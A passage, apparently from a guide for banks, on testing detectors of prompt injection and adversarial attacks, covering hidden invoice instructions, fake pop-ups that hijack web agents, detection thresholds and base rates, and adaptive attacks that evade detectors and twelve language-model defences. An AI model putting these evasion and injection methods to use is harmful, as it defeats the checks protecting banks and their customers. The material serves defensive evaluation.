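The five search patterns caught two of the nine attacks, with almost no false alarms. No detector caught more attacks with fewer false alarms. Horizon-Labs caught the most attacks, but harmless inserted clauses also raised its scores, so it was partly detecting that somebody had edited the contract. In practice, a bank doesn't have a clean copy to compare against, and edited contracts are normal.

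Some detectors flag an attack when it is presented alone but miss it inside a document. ProtectAI v1 flagged three of the four bluntest attacks when they were presented alone, but flagged them only 2% of the time when they were inside contracts. Biswas found a similar effect in ProtectAI v2 and showed that the added length was not the cause. A bank should therefore test a detector on whole documents that contain attacks, rather than on a list of attack sentences.

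### Large language models as judges of contracts

Large language models did much better. Heimann and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude models whom an instruction was addressed to and what effect it would have. Claude Opus 4.8 raised no false alarms on either set of contracts and scored every altered contract above its original. The cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 wrongly flagged 1.7% of the private contracts and 5.0% of the public ones. In 80% of cases, it also flagged a harmless request that AI reviewers include the contract's date.

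Having Opus recheck only what Haiku flagged removed these errors on the private contracts and still caught 90% of the attacks. It cost less than a sixth as much as using Opus for everything. But attacks that Haiku misses never reach Opus.

These results are far better than those of the judges in Liu's study, which used much smaller models and a different question. But they are early results from a company with an interest in contract review, and the attacker did not adapt to the judge. There were no false alarms on 683 contracts, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.4%.

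The models also caught some false claims that a contract's terms had already been reviewed or were outside the review. No small classifier could reliably tell these claims from harmless text, since they contain no instruction. A bank could face the same problem with a loan application stating that another department has already checked the applicant's income. The assistant should look for that check in the bank's own records rather than search the application for injected instructions.

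### Misses with very low scores

A bank that relaxes its other checks when a document gets a very low score may miss attacks. Biswas tested whether a very low score is evidence of safety, using ProtectAI v2 and two sizes of Prompt Guard 2. Each detector's threshold was set to give 1% false alarms on ordinary prompts and then kept for other kinds of text. The share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%.

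Biswas measures how confident a detector is when it misses an attack with

$$S = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}(1-p_i)$$

where $M$ is the set of missed attacks and $p_i$ is the score of each. $S$ was between 0.99 and 1.00 in every test with enough misses to measure it. This sounds alarming, but it follows largely from the thresholds, which were between 0.004 and 0.028. A missed attack must score below the threshold, so $S$ could not have been less than about 0.97.

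The calibration results are stronger evidence. A detector is well calibrated if, for example, 20% of the texts it scores at 0.2 are attacks. Its calibration error is the average gap between its scores and the actual shares of attacks. The larger Prompt Guard 2 had an error of only 0.062 on a set of documents, some with scams or misinformation inserted, but an error of 0.907 on the attacks alone. The attacks scored about 0.09 on average, so the detector would have caught fewer than one in five at the usual threshold of 0.5.

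The overall error looked good because only 60 of the 838 documents contained attacks. A detector that gave every document a score of zero would have had an error of 60/838, or 0.072. A buyer should therefore ask for the scores on attacks separately.

Biswas also tested a language model as a judge. It missed 80.5% of the attacks that changed the form of the assistant's answer, for example by making the assistant reply in another language. The judge usually scored these attacks above harmless documents (AUC 0.91), but its threshold had been chosen on short prompts and was too high for instructions inside documents.

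An undetected attack can still fail, so Biswas tested the attacks on two small language models with no other defence. 41% succeeded on one model and 43% on the other. The attacks that the two larger detectors missed succeeded 38–44% of the time, and those they caught succeeded 37–46% of the time. There was no sign that these detectors were better at catching the attacks that were more likely to succeed.

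### Retraining on the attacks

A supplier can respond to missed attacks by adding them to the training data. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tried this with agents that use websites. A bank's assistant might use a website to look up a company or download a statement.

The attacker placed a pop-up on a page, such as an ordinary sign-in request. Its button led to the attacker's site or downloaded a file. An attack counted as a compromise if the agent typed into the fake sign-in page, granted a permission or requested the file before the detector raised an alarm. The computer-use agent saw only screenshots, while the browser-use agent also received a list of the page's buttons and links.

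WARD, a detector that examines web pages, barely helped at first. After Zhang and colleagues retrained it on the attack pages, it stopped every attack but raised many more false alarms on harmless pop-ups.

| | Computer-use agent: original WARD | Computer-use agent: retrained | Browser-use agent: original WARD | Browser-use agent: retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromises | 91.5% | 0% | 87.0% | 0% |
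| False alarms on harmless pop-ups | 1.1% | 38.9% | 1.1% | 76.7% |

The detector had probably learned to distrust pop-ups in general. Its false alarm rate on harmless pop-ups from another benchmark also rose, from zero to more than 40%. The original compromise rates come from fixed attack pages, so the drop to zero doesn't measure how well the retrained detector would withstand an attacker who changes the page to evade it. In 2025 Nasr and colleagues had already defeated twelve published defences by adapting their attacks.

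Zhang and colleagues also tested DeAction, which checks each proposed action against the user's task. It cut the compromise rate from 92.0% to 60.9% for the computer-use agent and from 89.3% to 70.4% for the browser-use agent. On harmless pages, it raised false alarms in 5 of 60 runs for the computer-use agent and 43 of 60 for the browser-use agent.

Detection was difficult for DeAction because signing in is often a normal part of a task, and the picture it examined did not show the button's true destination. A bank's check should read the account number in the payment order itself, not the assistant's description of the payment.

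### HiddenLayer's own figures

HiddenLayer does not appear to have published a detection rate or false alarm rate for its prompt-injection detector together with a description of the test, and no outside tester appears to have published either rate. Liu left out commercial detectors that run only as a paid service, and Heimann and colleagues tested only detectors whose weights anyone can download.

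HiddenLayer's *AI Detection & Response Release Notes* (2025) say that version 5 of the detector, released in June 2025, had "significantly lower false positives across the board", but give neither the old rate nor the new one. They also show why a buyer should ask about settings. Until April 2025, the product's Quick Scan mode scanned only the first 512 tokens of an input, so it would not have reached an instruction on the third page of an invoice. It now scans the whole input, which takes longer for long documents.

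HiddenLayer's *Evaluating Prompt Injection Datasets* warns that public test sets go out of date. That is a fair reason not to rely on one public score, but HiddenLayer could still publish results on a new test set and describe how it made the set. Without such results, a bank has to run its own test, using its own documents and tool outputs.

### Limiting what the assistant may do

Even the best detector in Liu's AgentDojo test missed 18% of attacks, so an attacker who sent ten different malicious invoices could expect about two to get through. Liu therefore recommends using a detector as a filter in addition to limits on the system.

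In the invoice case, the simplest limit is to let the assistant draft payments but not send them. Ordinary software that doesn't read the invoice can then apply fixed rules, such as accepting only accounts already in the supplier's record and requiring a phone call to the supplier before anyone changes that record. The hidden line may still fool the assistant, but the payment won't go to the new account, even if the detector gave the invoice a score of zero.

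A stricter design, used in a system called CaMeL, keeps the untrusted text away from the model that plans the work. That model sees only the clerk's request and writes the plan, which is to read the amount, find the supplier's account in the bank's records and draft the payment. Another model reads the invoice but has no tools and can return only the amount. The hidden line can't change the payee, because the account number comes from the bank's records. It could still change the amount from $8,400 to $84,000, so the software should compare the amount with the purchase order.

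Other systems limit each tool call. Munirathinam describes ClawGuard, which blocks calls that break rules the user has confirmed, and Prismata, which restricts a web agent's actions when their source is less trusted. He argues that such limits complement detectors, because a detector estimates whether an attack is under way and the limits reduce the damage if the attack succeeds.

Limiting what an assistant can do makes it less useful. If it can't pay a new supplier, a person has to, and a clerk who approves 200 correct drafts a day may stop reading them. The bank can reduce this burden by asking for approval only when a payment is large or its details differ from the records. The approval screen should show the account number from the payment order next to the one on file, because the assistant's summary may include the attacker's false details.

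The most useful limit on the analyst's assistant is to remove any tool that can send information out. A document could then no longer make the assistant email secret files to the document's author, but it could still make the assistant leave a unit out of the summary. Checking each sentence of the summary against the original won't reveal an omission. A separate program can list every place and unit named in the original and mark those that the summary leaves out. The analyst still has to read the original when the decision is important.

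## Measuring detection rates and false alarms

Nearly all the detectors described so far produce a score, for example from the distances between queries, the stability of an image's label or a classifier that reads invoices. Someone has to decide which scores count as alarms. A buyer also needs to know how rare attacks are, how many the supplier tested and how often an attacker can try again, because the same detection rate can be excellent or useless depending on these facts.

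### From a score to an alarm

The threshold is the score above which a detector raises an alarm. Suppose a bank runs a detector on 1,000 legitimate payments and 10 test attacks, with these invented results:

| Threshold | Attacks flagged (of 10) | Legitimate payments flagged (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 (20%) | 2 (0.2%) |
| 0.7 | 5 (50%) | 10 (1%) |
| 0.5 | 7 (70%) | 50 (5%) |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 catches five more attacks and flags 48 more legitimate payments. Improving the detection rate and the false alarm rate at the same time requires a better detector, because moving the threshold can't improve both.

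The usual method is to fix the false alarm rate first. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write the threshold as

$$\tau_\alpha = Q_{1-\alpha}\big(\{s(x) : x\in C\}\big)$$

where $C$ is a set of legitimate inputs, $s(x)$ is the score of each, and $\alpha$ is the false alarm rate that the owner will tolerate. $Q_{1-\alpha}$ is the score that a share $1-\alpha$ of those inputs do not exceed. For a 1% rate on 1,000 payments, the bank sorts the scores and puts the threshold just below the tenth highest. It doesn't need any attacks for this step, only for measuring the detection rate afterwards.

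### What the area under the curve hides

The ROC curve (short for receiver operating characteristic) plots the detection rate $d$ against the false alarm rate $f$ for every possible threshold. The AUC values in earlier sections are the area under this curve:

$$\text{AUC} = \int_0^1 d(f)\,df$$

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) gives every false alarm rate the same weight, although no bank would run a detector that flags 40% of its payments. False alarm rates below 0.1% cover a thousandth of the graph's width, so they can add at most 0.001 to the area. A detector that scores every attack above 99.9% of legitimate payments but below the other 0.1% has an AUC of 0.999, yet it catches no attacks at any threshold that flags fewer than 0.1% of legitimate payments.

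Tehabsim and colleagues tested four detectors that look inside a language model for signs that a user is trying to get round its restrictions. On a Llama 2 model, a detector called MTK had an AUC of 0.94 against one family of attacks, SAA, but caught only 11% of them at a threshold meant to give a 5% false alarm rate, because the attacks' scores were bunched just below the threshold. Letting the false alarm rate rise from 5.4% to 7.6% raised the detection rate to 100%. At a target false alarm rate of 1%, none of the four detectors had an average detection rate above 42% across twelve families of attack on any model, although the average AUC reached 0.96.

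AUC is less misleading for choosing between detectors. Škvára, Pevný and Šmídl (2023), in *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?*, compared four methods on a large collection of public datasets and found that most measures ranked them in the same order. Picking a detector by its AUC lost on average only 2.4% of the best available detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate, or 5.2% when the training data contained some anomalies. But a 1% false alarm rate is still too high for some products. Experts told the researchers that antivirus products can tolerate a rate of about 1 in 10,000 at most.

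A buyer can use AUC to shortlist detectors and then ask for each one's detection rate at a stated low false alarm rate. Another option is the partial AUC, the area under the curve up to a chosen false alarm rate, divided by that rate so that a perfect detector still scores 1.

### Five billion payments a year

The acceptable false alarm rate depends on the base rate of attacks. HiddenLayer's payments customer processes 5 billion transactions a year, or 13.7 million a day, so a false alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about 13,700 false alarms a day. If one transaction in a million is an attack on the fraud model and the detector catches 90% of these attacks, about 12 alarms a day would be real, or roughly one in 1,100.

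For a base rate $\pi$, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

Half the alarms are real when the two terms in the denominator are equal, which gives

$$f = \frac{\pi d}{1-\pi} \approx 0.9\times 10^{-6}$$

or about 9 false alarms per 10 million legitimate payments. The bank would then get 12 real alarms and 12 false ones a day. Improving the detection rate instead would achieve almost nothing. Even a detector that caught every attack would add only one or two real alarms a day to the 13,700 false ones.

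Axelsson made the same argument about software that detects break-ins on computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He assumed 20 suspicious records among a million a day. Even a detector that caught all of them would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. He also cited studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggest that most operators no longer trust an alarm that is wrong half the time. On that evidence, a false alarm rate of 9 in 10 million may still be too high.

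A test set with many attacks can hide how many of a detector's alarms would be false when attacks are rare. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, calculated that 89% of one prompt-injection detector's alarms would be real if one in ten inputs were an attack, but only 7% would be real at the same threshold if one in 1,000 were.

*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) puts one analyst's workload at 12 alerts an hour. At that rate, checking 13,700 alarms takes about 1,140 hours, or 143 people working an eight-hour day, while checking 24 alarms takes two hours. Erbacher, of the US Army Research Laboratory, made the same calculation for a network that receives about 120 million packets of data an hour. If 0.37% of those packets set off false alarms, the network would need nearly 37,000 analysts on every shift. The example is extreme because it treats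 each packet as a separate case, but the traffic figure dates from 2011 and networks have grown since.

Suppliers and researchers don't always mean the same thing by "false alarm rate". Erbacher found papers that used the term for the share of alarms that are false, and others that used it for the share of attacks missed. The bank's detector flags 0.1% of legitimate payments, yet 99.9% of its alarms are false, so a reader who mistakes one figure for the other will be wrong by a factor of about a thousand. "Detection rate" also has several meanings. A buyer can avoid the confusion by asking for four counts: attacks flagged, attacks missed, legitimate inputs flagged and legitimate inputs passed.

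The buyer also has to ask what counts as one input. *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* (2026) describes a surgical robot monitor that makes 15,850 decisions an hour, so a false alarm rate of 0.1% per decision would mean about 16 false alarms an hour. The contract tests showed the same problem in text detectors that read a document in pieces. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) describes a detector that splits a 2,000-word document into 402 windows. The false alarm rate per window would have to be about 0.0025% to keep the rate for the whole document at 1%.

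### Fifty flights without a miss

The bank has millions of legitimate payments to test on. An armed force that wants to know how often its drone's detector misses a disguised vehicle may be able to afford only a few dozen flights. Suppose it makes 50 flights over disguised vehicles and the detector flags the disguise every time. If the true miss rate is $m$, the chance of this happening is $(1-m)^{50}$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that the result still allows at 95% confidence:

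$$m = 1-0.05^{1/50} \approx 0.058$$

So the detector's true miss rate for disguised vehicles could be nearly 6% even though it missed none in the test. When there are no misses in $n$ trials, the upper limit on the miss rate is roughly $3/n$. Bringing it down to 1% takes 299 flights without a miss. A single miss in 50 flights raises the limit to about 9%, although the observed miss rate is 2%.

These figures assume that the trials are independent. If the 50 flights were five passes over each of ten printed patches, and the detector nearly always gave the same answer for the same patch, the armed force learned little more than it would have from ten flights. After ten trials without a miss, the miss rate could still be as high as 26%. Testers with a limited budget should try more patches, vehicles and kinds of ground before repeating any.

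A confidence interval reflects only the chance variation from testing on a sample. It doesn't account for disguises unlike any in the test, or for attackers who design a disguise to evade the detector.

By the same rule, the bank needs about 3.3 million legitimate payments in a row without an alarm to show that its false alarm rate is below 9 in 10 million. That is less than six hours of traffic, but traffic from a Sunday night would be a poor guide to the false alarm rate in the week before Christmas.

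### One attempt and a whole campaign

Detection rates usually describe a single attempt, while most attackers can make more than one. Suppose a detector flags 95% of attempts and an attacker makes 60 independent ones. If nobody blocks him after an alarm, his chance of getting at least one past the detector is

$$1-0.95^{60} \approx 0.95$$

If the bank blocks him at the first alarm, his chance of completing all 60 attempts is $0.05^{60}$, which is effectively zero. Blocking therefore stops an attack such as HopSkipJump, which needs thousands of queries. Even a detector that flags only 1% of the queries will raise its first alarm after about 100 of them on average, long before the attack can finish.

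Blocking does less against a thief who needs only one success. He still has a 5% chance on his first try, and if he uses a new stolen card each time, 60 cards give him the same 95% chance as before. His main limit is then the price of the cards. At $20 each and a 5% chance per card, he will need 20 cards on average, which cost $400. A successful payment in the earlier example was worth $400, so he breaks even. Against a detector that catches 90%, he needs ten cards on average and makes $200, so a few percentage points in the detection rate can decide whether the attack is profitable.

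The attempts may not be independent. If a detector catches 95% of disguises every time and never catches the other 5%, a thief gains nothing by repeating one disguise 60 times. But once he finds one that works, he can use it on every card he has. An average detection rate is a poor measure of this risk. On a Mistral model, MTK caught all the SAA attacks in Tehabsim and colleagues' main test but only 11% of those made with another method, AutoDAN. Its average across the twelve families was 61%, but an attacker who could choose would use AutoDAN.

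False alarms build up over a customer's payments in the same way. HiddenLayer's customer had more than 50 million users, who each made about 100 payments a year on average. At a false alarm rate of 0.1% per payment, an average user has a 9.5% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A company that blocked accounts at the first alarm would lock out nearly 5 million people a year.

### Choosing a threshold by cost

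Both kinds of error cost money, so the owner can look for the threshold with the lowest total. The expected cost per payment is

$$\pi(1-d)\,C_{\text{miss}} + (1-\pi) f\,C_{\text{false}}$$

The table shows four invented thresholds for a bank with 13.7 million payments and 13.7 attacks a day. We assume that a missed attack costs $400 and a false alarm costs $5, which is five minutes of an analyst's time at $60 an hour. The last column shows the total cost if a missed attack costs $40,000 instead.

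| Detection rate | False alarm rate | False alarms a day | Missed attacks a day | Daily cost, $400 a miss | Daily cost, $40,000 a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 13,700 | 1.4 | $69,000 | $123,000 |
| 70% | 0.005% | 685 | 4.1 | $5,100 | $168,000 |
| 50% | 0.0005% | 69 | 6.9 | $3,100 | $274,000 |
| 20% | 0.00005% | 7 | 11.0 | $4,400 | $438,000 |
| No detector | – | 0 | 13.7 | $5,500 | $548,000 |

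If a miss costs $400, the cheapest setting lets half the attacks through, and catching 90% of them costs more than 12 times as much as having no detector. If a miss costs $40,000, perhaps because the thief sells his disguise to others, catching 90% becomes cheaper than catching half, and the bank should hire the analysts. It makes sense to estimate the cost of a miss carefully before debating which detector has the better curve.

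The base rate matters just as much, because it multiplies the cost of misses. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) points out that the owner may have to estimate how common unknown attacks are. A bank can't directly count attacks it never noticed, but it can repeat the calculation with ten times as many attacks and with a tenth as many, and see whether the best threshold changes. The $5 figure is also too low if a false alarm stops a payment, since the customer may move to another bank.

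The number of staff sometimes determines where the alarm threshold is set. Škvára and colleagues note that security officers often investigate only a fixed number of the most suspicious cases each day. If a bank has two analysts who each handle 12 alarms an hour for eight hours, they can deal with 192 a day. The bank then sets the threshold to produce about that many alarms and measures how many of them are attacks.

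An armed force can't put a price on a missed launcher so easily, but it can compare the two errors. If a commander would accept 500 unnecessary second looks to avoid missing one launcher, the drone should look again whenever the chance of a disguise is above about 1 in 500. Turning a score into that chance requires a base rate, which nobody has for an enemy's next disguise. A limit on extra looks, such as five per flight, is more practical, and the armed force can set it using flights over similar ground with no disguised vehicles.

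### Testing on the organisation's own traffic

A threshold set on one kind of input may give a very different false alarm rate on another. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds to give a 5% false alarm rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a tidy public collection of instructions. On real chatbot conversations, MTK's false alarm rate was 12% to 27%, depending on the model. With only 200 prompts used to set the threshold, chance could explain a rate of up to about 9%, but not 12% or higher.

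The wrong threshold also inflated the detection rate. On Llama 2, MTK caught 97% of attacks while flagging 24% of the real conversations. When the researchers reset the threshold on real conversations, the false alarm rate fell to 5% and the detection rate fell to 57%. A supplier who reports detection from one dataset and false alarms from another could advertise 97% detection and 5% false alarms for this detector, though no threshold in the test achieved both on real traffic.

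When an organisation tests a detector on its own traffic, the sample should include harmless inputs that look like attacks. Shire and Kim trained a prompt-injection detector that did almost perfectly on ordinary test data but flagged 31% of harmless prompts about security topics from public collections. A bank's security team writes such text every day. Adding 419 harmless examples to the training data cut false alarms from 48% to 0.1% on prompts the researchers had specially prepared, but the rate on the public prompts stayed at 31%. After a supplier fixes a set of false alarms, the bank should check the fix on examples the supplier hasn't seen. Results on ordinary web pages can't replace that check, as Liu found with tool outputs.

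### Keeping the test honest

The bank needs separate data sets for training the detector, setting the threshold and running the final test. If it tunes the threshold on the final test set, the results will look better than they should. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found that 73% had at least partly used information in training that would not be available in practice.

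The bank should keep all the attacks from some tools for the final test, because two attacks from the same tool can be nearly identical and a random split could put one in the training data and the other in the test. It should not give these attacks to the supplier, whose detector may already have learned from public benchmarks. It should also train on older payments and test on newer ones, since a detector in use has to catch fraud that occurs after its training.

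The attacks and the legitimate inputs should come from the same kind of source. Arp and colleagues trained a detector of malicious Android apps on harmless apps from Google's store and harmful ones from Chinese stores. It caught 96% of the harmful apps, but 85% when both kinds came from Google's store. One of the strongest signs of a harmless app had been a link to Google's store, so the detector had partly learned where an app came from. A bank could make the same mistake if it compared real payments with scripted attacks whose amounts were all rounded to whole dollars.

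### Rechecking after installation

Nearly all payments are legitimate, so the share that raises an alarm is close to the false alarm rate. The bank can track this share without investigating every alarm. If a detector normally raises about 75 alarms a day, chance alone will usually keep the count between about 58 and 92. A run of days at 120 means something has changed, though the cause may not be an attack. A sudden drop to 20 is also worth investigating, because the detector may have stopped receiving some of its data.

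The alarm count doesn't measure missed attacks. To check for those, the bank can replay its reserved test attacks every month and add new ones it discovers through customers' disputes. It should also replay them whenever the supplier updates the detector, because an old threshold may be useless after retraining. When Shire and Kim trained the same detector five times with different random starting points, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.90.

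An update that catches a new attack can also make the detector miss attacks it used to catch. MTK compares each prompt with a stored set of harmless and harmful examples, and Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the harmful ones with examples that resembled SAA attacks. On Llama 3, the detection rate for SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while the average for the other eleven attack families fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, the same change lowered the detection rate for SAA from 44% to 32% and the average for the others from 47% to under 10%. A bank that tested the Llama 3 update only on SAA would have seen the improvement but missed the decline in detection of other attacks.

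## Testing a detector against an attacker who knows about it

A bank that replays its reserved attacks every month learns whether its detector still catches those attacks. But a real attacker can study the detector and keep changing an attack until it gets through. The bank therefore also needs skilled people to test the detector this way.

A test against an attacker who knows about the detector can easily overstate how good the detector is. If no attack gets through, the detector may be good or the testers may have attacked it badly, and the result is the same either way. Researchers have repeatedly credited the detector when the attack was weak, and several steps of the procedure are there to prevent this.

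### Agreeing on the attacker

The testers and the supplier should first agree in writing what the attacker knows, what access he has, how much he can change and what counts as success. The table gives reasonable terms for three systems.

| | Card-fraud model with a cloud monitor | Vehicle recogniser with an on-board detector | Invoice assistant with a public detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The type of model, and that a monitor exists | Everything, from a captured drone | The detector's weights, but not the bank's settings |
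| Access | Sees only whether each payment goes through | Unlimited trials on the captured copy, none in flight | Unlimited trials on his own copy, a few invoices to the bank |
| Budget | The fields a thief can change, at a stated cost | A pattern of a stated size, seen from stated heights and angles | Any text that fits in an invoice |
| Goal | An approved fraud and no alarm | No vehicle reported and no alarm | A payment to a new account and no alarm |

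Each goal has two parts, and an attack succeeds only if it achieves both. If a disguised payment passes the monitor but the fraud model declines it, the attack has failed.

The supplier also has to stop changing the detector before the test starts. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), by Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, by an attacker who uses knowledge of the defence and is limited only by the agreed terms. If the supplier changes the detector to stop that attack, the testers have to attack the new version. They should measure its false alarms again, since retraining can raise them sharply, as it did with WARD.

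Carlini and Wagner's 2017 study of ten detectors used three levels of attacker knowledge. The attacker might not know that the detector exists, might know how its developers trained it but not have the finished detector, or might have full knowledge of it. Testing the first and last levels can make the middle one unnecessary. If an attack that ignores the detector already works, the attacker doesn't need to know more, and if a fully informed attacker fails, a less informed one should fail too. Relying on that failure is safe only if the fully informed attack was competent, which is hard to ensure.

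### Attacks that ignore the detector

Testing should begin with attacks on the model alone, because they take little effort to run and a detector that misses them needs no further testing. These attacks must still be strong. One of the ten detectors read the inner layers of an image classifier and caught 99% of simple attacks, such as the fast gradient sign method. When Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack, the best version of the detector they could train caught 81%, with a false alarm rate of 28%. HiddenLayer's MalwareRL demonstration, in which a standard tool set off the monitor, belongs to this easy stage.

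If the detector does well, the testers should find out why. Another of the ten detectors looked for unusual patterns in pictures of handwritten digits and seemed to work. It was picking up changes in the pixels around the edge, which are nearly always black and which the attacks had slightly brightened. An attacker could avoid detection by leaving those pixels alone, and the pattern disappeared on colour photographs, which have no such border.

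### Attacking the model and the detector together

The next step is to search for an input that fools the model and passes the detector at the same time. In general form, the attacker solves

$$\min_{x'\in B(x)}\; \ell_{\text{model}}(x') + \lambda\,\max\big(0,\; s(x')-\tau\big)$$

where $B(x)$ is the set of altered inputs that the perturbation budget allows. The term $\ell_{\text{model}}$ falls to zero once the model gives the answer the attacker wants. The detector's score is $s(x')$ and its alarm threshold is $\tau$, so the last term disappears once the input no longer raises an alarm. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the search cares about the detector.

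A badly chosen weight can make the attack fail. Suppose the threshold is 0.5. Image A fools the model ($\ell_{\text{model}}=0$) but has a detector score of 0.9. Image B doesn't quite fool the model ($\ell_{\text{model}}=0.1$) and has a score of 0.45. With $\lambda=1$, A totals 0.4 and B totals 0.1, so the search continues from B, which needs only a small further change. With $\lambda=0.1$, A totals only 0.04, so the search continues from A, although the detector flags it. The testers should try several weights before concluding that the detector withstands the attack.

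Carlini and Wagner's attack on a handwritten-digit classifier with a built-in detector needed no separate term for evading detection. Grosse and colleagues had added an eleventh class for adversarial examples to the classifier's ten digit classes, then retrained the network to put attacks there. When the attacker ignored this change and built examples against the original network, the retrained network put 98.5% of them in the eleventh class.

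The protected network is still a classifier, now with an eleventh class for adversarial pictures. Carlini and Wagner ran their usual attack on it directly, looking for the smallest change that gave a chosen digit the highest score of all eleven classes. Any picture that meets this condition fools the classifier and avoids the "adversarial" class. They evaded the detector every time, while raising the average distance from the original picture by only about 10%, from 2.05 to 2.26. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the attack spreads the change evenly over a digit picture's 784 pixels, this is a rise from about 19 grey levels per pixel to about 21, out of 256.

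A similar detector, by Gong and colleagues, was a separate network. Carlini and Wagner joined it to the classifier by inventing an eleventh score:

$$G(x)_{11} = \big(Z_D(x)+1\big)\cdot \max_j Z_F(x)_j$$

Here $Z_F(x)_j$ is the classifier's raw score for digit $j$, and $Z_D(x)$ is the detector's raw score, which is positive for a suspect picture. If the highest digit score is 12 and the detector's score is 0.5, the eleventh score is 18 and the output is "adversarial". If the detector's score is −0.5, the eleventh score is 6 and the output is the digit. The combined function behaves like one ordinary classifier, so the usual attack works on it unchanged. The attack again succeeded every time, at an average distance of 2.31.

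### When a failed attack is only a weak one

The same construction failed against a third detector, which switches off random parts of the network, classifies the picture 30 times and raises an alarm if the answers vary too much. Carlini and Wagner built an eleventh score from the amount of variation, ran the attack, and found that the detector caught 60% of the adversarial examples. Testers who stopped there would have reported that the detector was fairly robust.

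The detector measured variation in the final probabilities, which are on a different scale from the raw scores, so no single setting could balance the parts of the attack. Carlini and Wagner dropped the detector's formula and instead looked for a picture that many randomly thinned copies of the network all put in the same wrong class, since there is little variation to detect when the copies agree. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

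The detector still forced the attacker to make larger changes. For digits, the average distance rose from 2.05 to 3.68, close to the point where a person would notice the change. For small colour photographs, the required change grew about fivefold, but people still couldn't see it. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only one of the ten detectors they hadn't completely broken.

Gradient attacks can also fail because the defence hides the gradient. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner called this problem obfuscated gradients. They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2018, found that seven depended on it, and got past all seven at least in part. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists three forms:

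- **Shattered gradients** come from a step that has no usable gradient, such as rounding every pixel to one of eight levels. A tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect on the output, so the attack has nothing to follow.
- **Stochastic gradients** come from random changes to the input or the network, which make the gradient point in a different direction each time.
- **Exploding or vanishing gradients** come from running a network many times in a row, which makes the gradient enormous or almost zero.

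In each case the adversarial examples may still be there, and only the usual way of finding them has gone. For rounding, the testers can keep the rounding step when they compute the model's answer but leave it out when they compute the gradient. For a randomised defence they average the gradient over many random draws:

$$\bar g(x) = \frac{\nabla f(x;\,r_1)+\nabla f(x;\,r_2)+\dots+\nabla f(x;\,r_n)}{n}$$

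Each $r$ is one random setting of the defence, and the attack follows the average $\bar g$. An attacker who designs a printed patch to work from many distances and angles uses the same averaging.

By 2020 the developers of nearly all new defences were running their own adaptive tests, but this did not solve the problem. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) took thirteen such defences from leading conferences and got past every one. When contacted, the developers of twelve accepted that the attacks worked, and those of the other did not reply.

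The developers' tests had often failed because they reused an attack that had broken an older defence without adapting it to the new one, or because they optimised a quantity that doesn't measure whether the attack succeeds. For example, if a detector flags any score outside the range 0.2 to 0.6, an attack that pushes the score as low as possible will end near zero and be flagged, however well the search works. Tramèr and colleagues used no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the developers had tried.

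One of their methods threatens every detector that relies on a network's internal features, as GeoDetect does. The attacker alters a picture of a launcher until its features at some inner layer match those of a real picture of a lorry. A detector that uses those features then gets nearly the same numbers as it would for the lorry.

No single attack would have broken all thirteen defences, so Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive testing can't be automated. A supplier that reports only the result of a standard attack program has therefore not finished the test. Some simple checks can still expose a weak attack:

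- It should succeed easily against the model without the detector.
- Success should rise, or at least not fall, when the attack gets more steps or a larger budget. With no limit on the change it should reach almost 100%, because the attacker can simply replace a launcher picture with a lorry picture.
- An attack with full access should do at least as well as one that sees only the outputs. Tramèr and colleagues sometimes did better with black-box methods, which is a sign that the gradients were misleading.

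The testers should count an attack as successful on an input if any of their methods works on it, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner recommend. Suppose one method succeeds on 60 of 100 pictures and another succeeds on 50, including 20 of those 60. The testers should report a 90% success rate, because a real attacker who can rehearse will use whichever method works on his picture.

### Transferred attacks

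An attacker who doesn't have the bank's detector can train his own and hope that his examples work on both. To test this, Carlini and Wagner split the digit pictures in half and trained a network with an eleventh class on each half. They built their examples with full access to one network and tried them on the other. The examples succeeded 98% of the time, the same rate as between two unprotected networks, and the average distance was 5.3 instead of 5.1.

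So the detector gave almost no protection even though the attacker had never seen it. But without access, the attacker had to make much larger changes to the images. An attacker with full access needed an average distance of only 2.26. People begin to notice changes to these digits at about 3.8, so a person looking at the pictures might have caught many of the transferred attacks. A bank that scores millions of payments without human review would not have that safeguard.

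### Human testers and twelve language-model defences

Gradients are a poor guide to attacks on language models because an attacker has to change whole words. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used automated searches and human attackers as well as gradients to attack twelve published or commercial defences. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection, and others to stop users from getting harmful answers.

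Three of the defences added protective wording to the model's instructions, three trained the model on known attacks, four were separate detectors that filtered text, and two relied on a secret that the attacker wasn't supposed to know. The original papers reported attack success rates close to zero for most of them. Nasr and colleagues chose an attack to suit each defence and achieved a success rate above 90% against most of them. They checked the successful attacks by hand, because an automated attacker sometimes exploits the scoring program without achieving the real goal.

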